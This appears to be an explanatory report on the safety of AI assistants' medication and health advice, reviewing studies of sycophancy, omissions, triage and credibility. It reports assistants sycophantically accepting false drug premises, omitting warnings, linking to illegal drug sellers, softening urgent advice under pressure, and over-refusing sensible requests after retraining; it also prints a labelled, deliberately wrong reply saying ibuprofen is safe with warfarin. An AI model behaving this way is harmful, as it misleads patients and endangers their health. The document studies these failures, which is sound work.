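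A question about stopping a drug needs a different answer from a question about its side effects. An assistant may be right that a drug can cause nausea, but someone deciding whether to take tonight's tablet also needs to know whether they can stop at once or must reduce the dose gradually, and whom to call first. If the assistant only confirms the nausea, the user may take that as a reason to quit.

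An assistant's answer can also make someone more likely to stop a medicine, even if it doesn't recommend stopping. Andrikyan and colleagues asked Copilot about simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and got the answer that 295 drugs interact with it and that some of the interactions can be life-threatening. The researchers warn that answers like this may intimidate patients and make them less likely to take a prescribed medicine. The total is also little use to patients, who need to know whether they take any of those 295 drugs.

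### Accepting a false premise

Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen. A person who doesn't know this might ask an assistant why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, and an assistant that listed reasons would confirm the mistake. The person might then take both for the same headache and double the dose.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would go along with requests that treated a drug's generic and brand names as different medicines. They used 50 drugs, each with one generic and one brand name. Their earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, so any failure would not be due to a lack of knowledge. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sorted the replies into types, and people checked its grading.

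GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 model did best but rejected only 21. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are also out of date.

When Chen and colleagues then told the models they could refuse, rejections rose to 31 of 50 for GPT-4o and 32 for GPT-4 but barely changed for the Llama models. When the researchers also prompted the models to recall the facts about the drug names first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and gave the correct reason, compared with 31 for GPT-4o-mini. The smaller Llama model now refused 33 requests without explaining that the drugs were the same, which is safer than inventing a difference but doesn't correct the user's misunderstanding.

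These prompts would be hard to use at home, because someone who knew to ask the assistant to check whether acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug would not need the answer. A developer could add a general instruction to check the premises of every question, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write in advance the specific fact needed to correct each mistaken question.

Training worked better. The team trained GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama model on 300 examples of illogical drug requests with clear refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs that were not in the examples. GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason for 79% of the requests. The Llama model's rejection rate rose from 30% to 99%. The improvement also extended to requests that made false distinctions between writers and their pen names, so the models had learned something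 more general than a list of drugs.

The retraining also led the models to refuse some reasonable requests. When the researchers tried 20 such requests, the retrained GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and the Llama model with 12. The researchers consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals, but a tool that refused a quarter or more of sensible questions would not serve patients well.

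Chen and colleagues blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of being correct, and trace it to training that rewards helpfulness. The results fit this explanation because the models had the correct information and often used it when they were allowed to refuse. The January 2026 experiment suggests that some newer chatbots resist falsehoods better, though it tested fabricated medical claims rather than mistaken drug names.

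### Leaving out a warning or a step

Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions. Wu and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They rewrote 100 cases to hide the patients' identities and collected 4,249 possible actions for them, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as a harm of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three raters independently classed it as severe.

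The revised 2026 version of the study covers 20 well-known language models and four clinical tools. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Nearly every model did better on precision (the share of its recommendations that were appropriate) than on recall (the share of appropriate actions that it recommended).

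These scores weight errors by severity, with a mild error counting as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. If a case calls for two actions in the severe category, one in the moderate and four in the mild, their total weight is 2 × 24 + 8 + 4 = 60. A model that omits all four mild actions still has a recall of 56/60, or 93%, while one that omits a single severe action has a recall of 36/60, or 60%.

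The scoring is less informative about doses. A model that names the right medicine but gives a different dose or duration gets half credit, so a harmless rounding and a serious overdose could get the same score.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor doing nothing would carry a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any language model they tested. They argue from this that avoiding AI has risks of its own, particularly where specialists are scarce. The argument is fair for a doctor waiting weeks for a reply, but weaker for someone at home with a question about a painkiller, who can read the leaflet or ring a pharmacist, and for whom taking nothing is often safe.

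There are other reasons the percentages don't apply to the public. Doctors wrote the questions and included medical histories and test results that a patient might not mention. The cases were puzzling enough to need a specialist. The automated grader was strict and often marked a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting but a patient is less likely to supply.

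Even doctors leave out useful parts of an assistant's answer. In a randomised study within the same project, 101 physicians wrote plans for some of the cases, with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they left out many of its appropriate recommendations. Adding everything it suggested to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's.

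A model's omissions can also be much more harmful on some subjects than on others. *IatroBench* (2026) scores answers from 0 to 4 for the harm their omissions could cause. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on five of ten time-critical emergencies. It averaged 3.2 over five attempts at a scenario about harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour less dangerous for someone who will do it anyway. Anthropic's Opus averaged 0 on the same scenario, and DeepSeek averaged 0.2. GPT-5.2 may have held back information because the subject was sensitive. If so, the caution that developers build in to prevent harm can also cause dangerous omissions.

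### Errors in a tool for clinicians

Tools designed for doctors make fewer of these errors. The four clinical tools in NOHARM had the lowest rates of severe error. All four search medical articles or guidelines before they write, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Their performance also fell less than that of general models when irrelevant details of a case changed.

OpenEvidence is a prominent product of this type. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), its partners include the JAMA Network and the New England Journal of Medicine, and the company claims it has supported over 200 million clinical consultations. Both doctors and pharmacists use such tools, so a pharmacist who is supposed to catch an error could instead pass on one from the tool to a patient.

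Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested OpenEvidence with specific questions about drug treatment. They found inaccuracies in its answers and in its summaries of the sources it cited, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin association of health librarians. The errors in the summaries are more troubling, because a busy reader can read the summary instead of the source.

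The references appear to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that the tool returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the references supported the tool's claims, so their result is compatible with Wilson's. A doctor who clicks on a citation could find a real article in a respected journal that the tool has described wrongly.

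Two years earlier, Andrikyan and colleagues had described how this can happen in Copilot. Copilot cited whole websites instead of particular passages, and could merge information into a statement that appeared in no source. For example, it might attach the adult dose from one paragraph to the children's instructions in the next. Searching a better library reduces the number of bad sources but does not rule out this kind of mistake.

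### Answering without asking about the person

An assistant that asks a question before answering could protect a person on warfarin who has a headache, a pregnant woman who asks about acne treatment, and a parent who has the stronger version of a syrup.

The Korea Consumer Agency inspected ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity and published the results in November 2026, with a survey of people who use AI to choose medicines. The Korea Daily's *AI prescription drugs* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity gave medical information based on symptoms alone, without checking the user's age, existing illnesses or current medicines. It does not report the same fault in Gemini or Claude.

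Companies can instruct an assistant to ask about other medicines before it recommends one, which doesn't require a new model. But most users want a quick reply and would find five questions before every answer tiresome. The useful questions depend on the drug. For ibuprofen, they include whether the patient takes blood thinners, has kidney disease or is pregnant. For a children's syrup, they include what strength is on the label. The assistant can also state the conditions under which its advice applies, but this only helps if the user reads them and knows whether they are met.

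The inspectors also sent each service three queries about how to buy prescription drugs that Korean law does not allow anyone to sell online. ChatGPT and Perplexity supplied links to purchasing agents every time, Claude did so once, and Gemini never did. Three queries are too few for a firm ranking. A service that supplied links half the time would have a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of supplying none in three queries, and the same chance of supplying them every time.

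The results show that three of the four assistants linked to an illegal seller at least once. This makes the assistants' failure to ask questions more dangerous, because a person who buys a prescription drug through such a link also bypasses the doctor and pharmacist who would normally ask them.

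## What gets lost between the user and the assistant

An assistant's training may include the fact that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together, but this only helps if the assistant finds out that the person takes warfarin. It must then interpret the message correctly and put the warning where the person will notice it, and the person has to understand the warning and act on it. Information can go missing at any of these points. When researchers type complete questions into a chatbot and doctors grade the replies, they test only what the assistant does with good information. To test the rest, researchers have to let members of the public ask in their own words and record what they decide to do.

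### An early experiment with voice assistants

Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) ran the founding study of this kind, *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*. Between December 2017 and February 2018, they invited 54 adults to a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston to ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems. Earlier researchers had read scripted sentences such as "I am depressed" to voice assistants themselves and noted the replies.

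Each participant read a short description of a situation and then gave it back, keeping only a card with any medical terms it contained. They could question the assistant however they liked for up to five minutes, and then told a researcher what they would do. The team wrote nine situations about medicines and four emergencies, and the right response to each depended on several facts. In one, a person with a nut allergy, asthma and a prescription for a blood thinner wants to know what to take for a headache.

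Participants gave up or ran out of time in 226 of the 394 tasks with complete data and named an action in the other 168. Of those actions, 49 (29%) could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) that could have caused death. Potentially harmful actions were more common in medicine tasks (39 of 116, about a third) than in emergencies (10 of 52, about a fifth).

A hospital doctor and a pharmacist separately rated the harm each action could cause, then settled their disagreements. They used a scale of 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) and 4 (death). Moderate harm was an injury that affects someone's ability to function or quality of life, and severe harm was one that interferes with these substantially. They rated the worst that could happen given everything in the scenario, including the possibility that the person would keep repeating the action. A rating of 4 therefore means that death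 was possible, however unlikely. An action that kills one person in ten thousand gets the same rating as one that kills half, so we can't estimate from the ratings how many deaths the 27 potentially fatal actions would cause.

Alexa had few chances to mislead participants because it rarely answered them. They failed to complete 125 of their 136 tasks with it, and only two of their actions were potentially harmful, compared with 27 when they used Siri, the assistant they trusted most.

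### How the harmful decisions came about

Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail. They attributed 13 to the assistant alone, 20 to the user alone, and 11 to both. Six types of error account for 34 of the cases.

| What happened | Cases | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The user left out part of the situation, and the assistant answered the incomplete question | 9 | User |
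| The user asked a complete question, and the assistant gave only part of the information | 7 | Assistant |
| The user asked a complete question, and the assistant gave wrong information | 6 | Assistant |
| The assistant failed on a complete question, and the user dropped details when trying again | 4 | Both |
| The user split the problem into several questions, and the assistant answered each correctly | 4 | User |
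| The assistant answered a complete question correctly, and the user misunderstood | 4 | User |

In 24 of the 44 cases, the user began with a complete and correct question, so telling people to be thorough would not have prevented most of these decisions. Some users learned to be less thorough. One participant had to help an elderly man who had grabbed his chest and collapsed. Siri garbled the first description into something about Watertown, so the participant simplified the question to what to do if someone falls down, leaving out the detail about his chest, which pointed to a heart attack. Siri found web pages about falls, and the participant decided to keep the man still and press on any bleeding.

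Another participant had to decide whether someone who takes Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, could safely take Chinese ginseng root for their immune system. The participant asked Alexa to define each. Alexa described ginseng as an aromatic root believed to have medicinal powers and Coumadin as an anticoagulant used to prevent or treat clots. The participant then said "FDA Ginseng", apparently to find the US drug regulator's view, and Alexa had no answer. The participant concluded, "I think it's safe to take." Bickmore's judges rated the worst possible outcome of that decision as death.

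Whether two substances are safe together depends on the pair. The problem was that none of the three requests named both substances, not that either definition was at fault. The word "anticoagulant" was a clue, but only for someone who already knew that herbs can interfere with anticoagulants. Ginseng, for example, may weaken warfarin, which could let a clot form. Alexa's last reply contained no safety information, and the participant seems to have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

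Bickmore and colleagues attribute this type of case to the user, which is debatable. The Alexa of 2018 could hardly connect one request to the next, and participants had to discover such limits by trial and error. Today's chatbots process the whole conversation, so one that received the same three questions could detect the combination, though it might still miss it if the user asked about the two substances in separate chats. Similarly, in the nine cases where users left something out, an assistant that asked about other medicines or conditions might have obtained the missing fact.

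Some participants also read approval into replies that gave none. One told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for chronic back pain, and asked how many drinks were all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until then, although alcohol and opioids together can stop a person's breathing. Another asked Google Assistant whether Xanax, a sedative, could be taken with melatonin, a sleep aid. It replied with a muddled passage from a website that listed the two as interacting, but the participant concluded that they could be taken together.

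The percentages from 2018 don't apply to current assistants. The sample was small, and the team included only native English speakers because the assistants had barely understood anyone else in a pilot. Bickmore and colleagues also acknowledge that they wrote scenarios beyond what the assistants could handle. Chatbots misunderstand sentences far less often, so the obvious next step was to repeat the experiment with them.

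### A larger experiment with chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 adults in the UK each complete up to two of ten medical scenarios between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers), or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses.

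Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best of five possible dispositions for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Every scenario also included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to choose what to mention. At the end, participants picked a disposition and named the conditions behind their choice.

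The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

| Model | Named a relevant condition on its own | A relevant condition came up in the conversation | Chose the best disposition on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
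| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When people asked the questions, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in people's final answers, so the larger drop came after a relevant condition had appeared on the screen.

People seem to have had little basis for choosing among a chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Participants named 1.33 on average, and 38.7% of those were correct, only slightly better than the 34% or so expected from picking blindly among the chatbot's suggestions. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes replies that often mixed good recommendations with poor ones.

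The scoring may exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favors longer lists, and the participants' lists were short. But the control group, scored the same way, named a relevant condition more than 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for people using chatbots, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

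The results for disposition, or where to go for care, were different. Across all four groups, people chose the best option 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Chatbot users did no better or worse than the control group, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The models' own errors were a large part of the problem here. They chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases when given the full scenario, so even perfect communication would have left more than four in ten people with the wrong advice.

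### What people left out and what the chatbots did with it

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed. The user added symptoms later in seven of those, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine the information stayed incomplete. In one conversation about gallstones, the user mentioned stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

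The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributes about half of the mistakes to "user error". That term is too harsh for leaving out a symptom the user had no reason to think important. Bean argues in the same article that users shouldn't have to write the perfect question. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Bean says doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

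People may also put less effort into writing for a machine. In an experiment at the University of Würzburg, 500 participants described either an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, believing that an AI chatbot or a doctor would read the report. The reports for the chatbot were less useful for a medical assessment, according to Techno-Science's *Patients do not behave the same way with an AI*. The belief alone made the difference, so participants weren't reacting to a bad chatbot. According to Bartsch, writing for the university, the team recommends showing users examples of good descriptions and programming the AI to ask for missing details.

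The chatbots also made errors. Twice in the 30 conversations, a chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, the response focused on a single irrelevant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot told a user to call an incomplete American phone number and also recommended Australia's emergency number, though all the participants were in the UK. Some users narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Others handled the conversation well. For example, a user whose scenario described the pain of a kidney stone noticed that Llama 3 had misunderstood and guided it to the right conclusion.

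In the most striking pair of conversations, two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first was told it might be a migraine or tension headache and advised to rest in a dark room, drink fluids and consider over-the-counter pain relief. The second was told it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and that they should go to the emergency room.

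The second participant had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the extra detail justified more urgent advice. In the first conversation, GPT-4o mistakenly gave a harmless explanation without asking how the headache had started. Even without that fact, a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, and the reply should have included that warning.

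The advice also involved medicines, although neither participant had asked about any. OPB reports that the chatbot recommended aspirin, but the transcript in The Star mentions only over-the-counter pain relief. That term includes aspirin and ibuprofen, which both make bleeding harder to stop.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often cite high scores on medical exam questions as evidence that a model is ready to give health advice. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams. They compared each model's score on a topic with how well people using that model did on the matching scenario. The exam scores were higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the right level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the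 exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

Like a vignette, an exam question comes with the relevant facts already chosen, and it ends when the model chooses an answer. The losses in Bean's experiment occurred when people decided what to type, before the model answered, and when they decided what to believe afterward.

Simulated patients did not behave like the real participants, although they seem a better test because they at least involve a conversation. The team had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge in each scenario and consult the same three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time. Their behavior was also much more uniform: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they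 chose the right disposition in all ten attempts or in none.

The simulation could still have been useful if it had shown which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers tested this by fitting a straight line through the results for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a 10-point difference among real people. For disposition, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, so a 10-point difference in the simulation corresponded to only 2 or 3 points among real people. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero, so the simulation did not show where people would struggle.

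A GP's column in BMJ Future Health (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Real patients don't give all their relevant symptoms in the opening sentence, and they include distracting details because they can't tell what matters. Bean's simulated patient had the full text of the scenario and instructions to put it in plain words and invent nothing. It presumably also processed every reply in full, which a tired or frightened person may not do.

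### Old models, invented patients and no medicines

Responding to the study, an OpenAI spokesperson said in an article carried by The Star that GPT-4o was no longer in use, and that newer models were much better at health questions and made fewer errors in urgent situations. But a GP who co-wrote the study argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions on triage suggest the same problems remain. The best-known recent triage test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, can't settle the matter because it involved no human users.

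More medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, since a model that was right every time on its own would have improved on Bean's three by only five points. There was more room for improvement on disposition, and newer models may well be better at it. But the objection is strongest when applied to conversation. The spokesperson also said that current ChatGPT models were roughly six times more likely than the earlier version to ask a follow-up question. If so, they could recover some of what users leave out. How much this helps depends on the starting rate, since a sixfold rise from 2% would reach only 12%.

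The participants were also acting out made-up scenarios, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University notes in The Star that people may talk differently about these than about their own health. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone in real pain can answer questions the scenario didn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply carefully than a volunteer earning £2.25. But Bean's participants had a written account of the symptoms, while people at home have to notice and describe their own, perhaps in a panic.

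The choice of scenarios is a more serious limitation for questions about medicines. The ten conditions included pneumonia, anaemia, tinnitus, ulcerative colitis and the common cold, and none of the scenarios depended on which medicine to take or avoid. Bickmore's experiment did include medicines, but it used assistants that worked differently from today's. Communication is unlikely to be easier for medicines, because someone who asks about a headache may not think to mention that they take warfarin.

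### Assistants that ask questions

The best evidence that asking questions helps comes from people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Google ran through its Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. The trial randomly assigned 13,917 users to five versions of an assistant built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four gathered more information, two with the questions doctors learn to ask and two with questions they chose themselves. When users later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the researchers checked whether it was among the assistant's first five suggestions.

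The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 28% more accurate than the user-guided one, and each was more accurate individually. The two that followed the doctors' questions included the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own, but the difference was not significant. So the gain seems to come more from asking questions at all than from using a particular list. Breda and colleagues say that all major consumer chatbots still let the user guide the conversation.

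Doctors who read the same transcripts did worse than the assistant at listing the right diagnosis, but they had not conducted the interviews and might have asked other questions. Only 1,228 of the trial's participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those reports will have been wrong. About a third of the roughly 40,000 people Google enrolled completed a conversation, so the results describe only those who did. The fixed questions covered the location, timing and severity of symptoms, what made them better or worse, and existing risk factors. Breda and colleagues don't list current medicines as a separate question, though it would be the most important one for someone on warfarin.

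Users also have to notice the assistant's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four smaller Google studies in which 163 people asked about their own health. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked several questions before it answered. In the second, the assistant scattered its questions through long answers. People said they valued the long answers, but only one participant in ten answered any of the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

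The team then moved the answer into a separate column, so that the main conversation contained only the questions. In the final study, 130 people tried this assistant and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the ordinary version's first replies, 90% contained no question, while 88% of the new assistant's contained a specific one. Participants found the new assistant more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. Because the assistants differed in both layout and behaviour, the study can't separate the effects of each. It also measured satisfaction but not whether the advice was correct.

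Newer models seem better at seeking out information they lack. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between a model's release date and its performance when it had to gather clinical information for itself, so release date accounts for about a quarter of the variation between models. The researchers found a ceiling of 68% and doubt that larger models alone will exceed it. That doubt looks premature now that Microsoft's MAI-DxO has reached 83% on very hard cases, although the tests differ.

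Developers can change some of this behaviour with an instruction. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction for handling a person's first approach to care. Failures at this first contact changed with the instruction, so at least part of the problem lay in how the task was set up. The researchers call this a structured demonstration, and it doesn't establish how much patients would benefit.

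More conversation can also make the advice worse. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model, in more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages. The chatbots recognised emergencies in the first few turns, including bleeding in pregnancy and possible meningitis in a child. But they tended to make their advice less urgent when the simulated user then played the problem down, for example by saying that there was only a tiny amount of blood or that it had basically stopped. The simulated users also mentioned the cost of a wasted trip, or reassurance from the internet or another clinician.

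A doctor would sometimes be right to change the advice when a patient says the bleeding has stopped, but patients can play down their symptoms, and in some emergencies the advice should stay the same. In the ChatGPT Health test's borderline cases, too, most of the shifts that followed a relative's or friend's reassuring remark were towards less urgent care. Simulated patients predicted real behaviour poorly in Bean's experiment, so *SIM-UT* is evidence that current chatbots can back down, but not of how often they do so with real people.

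None of these newer studies tests the step where most of the information was lost in Bean's experiment, between the assistant's reply and the user's decision. Breda's team scored the assistant's list of diagnoses but did not measure what participants understood from it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected conditional plans from newer models but did not give them to patients to carry out. A registered trial listed by Syfrah, NCT07250516, is designed to test this step. It randomly assigns members of the public to DeepSeek or a search engine and compares their decisions about common illnesses with their own first guesses, doctors' decisions and the model's own decisions.

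## How people judge whether an answer is credible

Users have to decide whether to believe a reply after reading it. People in Bean's experiment often saw a relevant condition in the conversation but then named something else. Advice about medicines is harder to judge because most people don't know enough pharmacology to test a claim about a drug. They have to rely on what they can see, such as how clearly the reply reads and whether it fits what they already thought.

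### A wrong answer that looks right

Suppose someone who takes warfarin asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache. This invented reply gives dangerous advice:

The following example of an AI health assistant's answer may seem credible, but it is dangerously wrong, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of serious bleeding: "Sorry to hear about your headache! Yes, you can take ibuprofen with warfarin. They work in different ways, so they don't affect each other. Take 200 to 400 mg with food, up to three times a day, and drink plenty of water. Ibuprofen is one of the world's most widely used painkillers. You can read more on the NHS page about warfarin."

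A reader who doesn't know the NHS's advice against this combination has at least six cues to go on.

| Cue | In the reply | What the reader may conclude | Why it doesn't test the drug fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Clear sentences without mistakes | Someone competent wrote this | Language models write wrong advice just as smoothly |
| Length | Dose, timing, food and water | The answer is thorough | None of the extra detail is about bleeding |
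| Confidence | "Yes, you can" | There is no doubt about it | The wording can be firm whatever the evidence |
| Warmth | "Sorry to hear about your headache!" | It has my interests at heart | Sympathy has no bearing on how two drugs interact |
| Link | The NHS page | The NHS agrees | The NHS advises the opposite |
| Match with prior belief | "Most widely used" | I've taken it for years without trouble | Those years may have been before warfarin |

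Now suppose the answer were no, because the combination makes bleeding more likely, and the reply suggested paracetamol instead. The reply could keep the same sympathy, clear sentences, length, link and confident tone. Only the match with prior belief would change, and for someone who thinks ibuprofen is harmless, that cue makes the wrong answer seem more credible.

### Why readers rely on cues

In the classic experiment on credibility, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on several topics, including whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. Some students saw an article attributed to a source they respected, such as a medical journal, while others saw the same article attributed to one they respected less, such as a popular magazine. Students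 learned the facts equally well from both, but more of them changed their opinion when they respected the source. A month later this difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their source.

Researchers have since tended to split a source's credibility into expertise (whether it knows the answer) and trustworthiness (whether it would give the answer honestly). *Can users trust AI doctors?*, from October 2026, makes the same split for medical chatbots, treating their honesty and their ability as separate judgements. A reader of the ibuprofen reply might be sure that the assistant is honest but still wonder whether it has accurate information about warfarin.

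A cue also has to catch the reader's eye. Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, drew on four years of research at Stanford University to explain how people assess websites. They notice some element of the site, judge it, and repeat this with other elements until they have an overall impression. A short summary, *Prominence-Interpretation Theory in Website Credibility* (2003), gives the idea as a formula:

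prominence × interpretation = credibility impact.

Because the two terms are multiplied, a cue that nobody notices has no effect, however much it would have hurt the answer's credibility. If the ibuprofen reply ended with a warning for people on blood thinners, but the reader stopped at "Yes, you can", the warning's prominence would be zero. Neither term has a unit, so the formula is useful for thinking about credibility but can't measure it.

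People often notice how a website looks when they judge its credibility. In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, 2,684 people compared live websites on topics such as health, and 46.1% of their comments mentioned the design. The next most common topic was how the site organised its information. A chatbot presents good and bad answers in the same neat window, so people who have learned to distrust shabby websites can't use that skill to judge its answers.

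According to dual-process theories, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, people examine an argument closely when they have both the motive and the ability, and otherwise rely on surface cues. The person with the headache has the motive but lacks the knowledge, so even after reading the reply three times, they can judge it only by those cues.

It is less clear how people judge advice when the stakes are higher. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, suggest that a serious risk, such as a child's high fever, may prompt people to think more analytically. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, draw on research in which severe or uncertain consequences push people towards their gut reactions. They showed 1,502 US adults advice that either matched common expectations or was accurate but counterintuitive. On a five-point scale,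 people rated the counterintuitive advice 0.20 points less credible for diet and cholesterol, and 0.48 points less credible for chest pain. The larger drop for chest pain could reflect either gut reactions or analytical thinking, because the counterintuitive advice was to treat the pain as acid reflux, which a careful reader would also question.

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed another shortcut, the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective and free of human bias. It might lead a reader to assume that the assistant has no reason to favour one painkiller over another. That may well be true, but the assistant can still get facts about the painkillers wrong.

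The evidence that everyone thinks this way is weak. Landrum's team expected people to see less political bias in an AI's advice about egg freezing than in a nurse's, but they didn't. The heuristic may matter more to people who distrust doctors. Participants who believed, for example, that they understood their own health better than most doctors tended to give higher competence ratings to an "AI nurse", a chatbot supposedly trained for health care. The correlation was only 0.18, so this scepticism explained about 3% of the variation in ratings (0.18² ≈ 0.03), and there was no such link for ChatGPT.

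### When readers don't know who wrote the answer

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how people judge medical advice when they have only the text. (NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) The researchers took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. A sixth of the questions were about medications and treatments. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, giving it 3 points for yes, 2 for maybe and 1 for no. Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high-accuracy, and the other 44% as low-accuracy.

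The team selected 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and ran three experiments with about 100 people in each. Every participant read ten answers. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they did about as well as chance. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

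In the second experiment, participants imagined that they were the patient and rated the answers without learning who had written them.

| Rating (scales run from 1 to 5) | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
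| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about the same as doctors' answers on all three. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers as the other two types, with no significant difference between the three.

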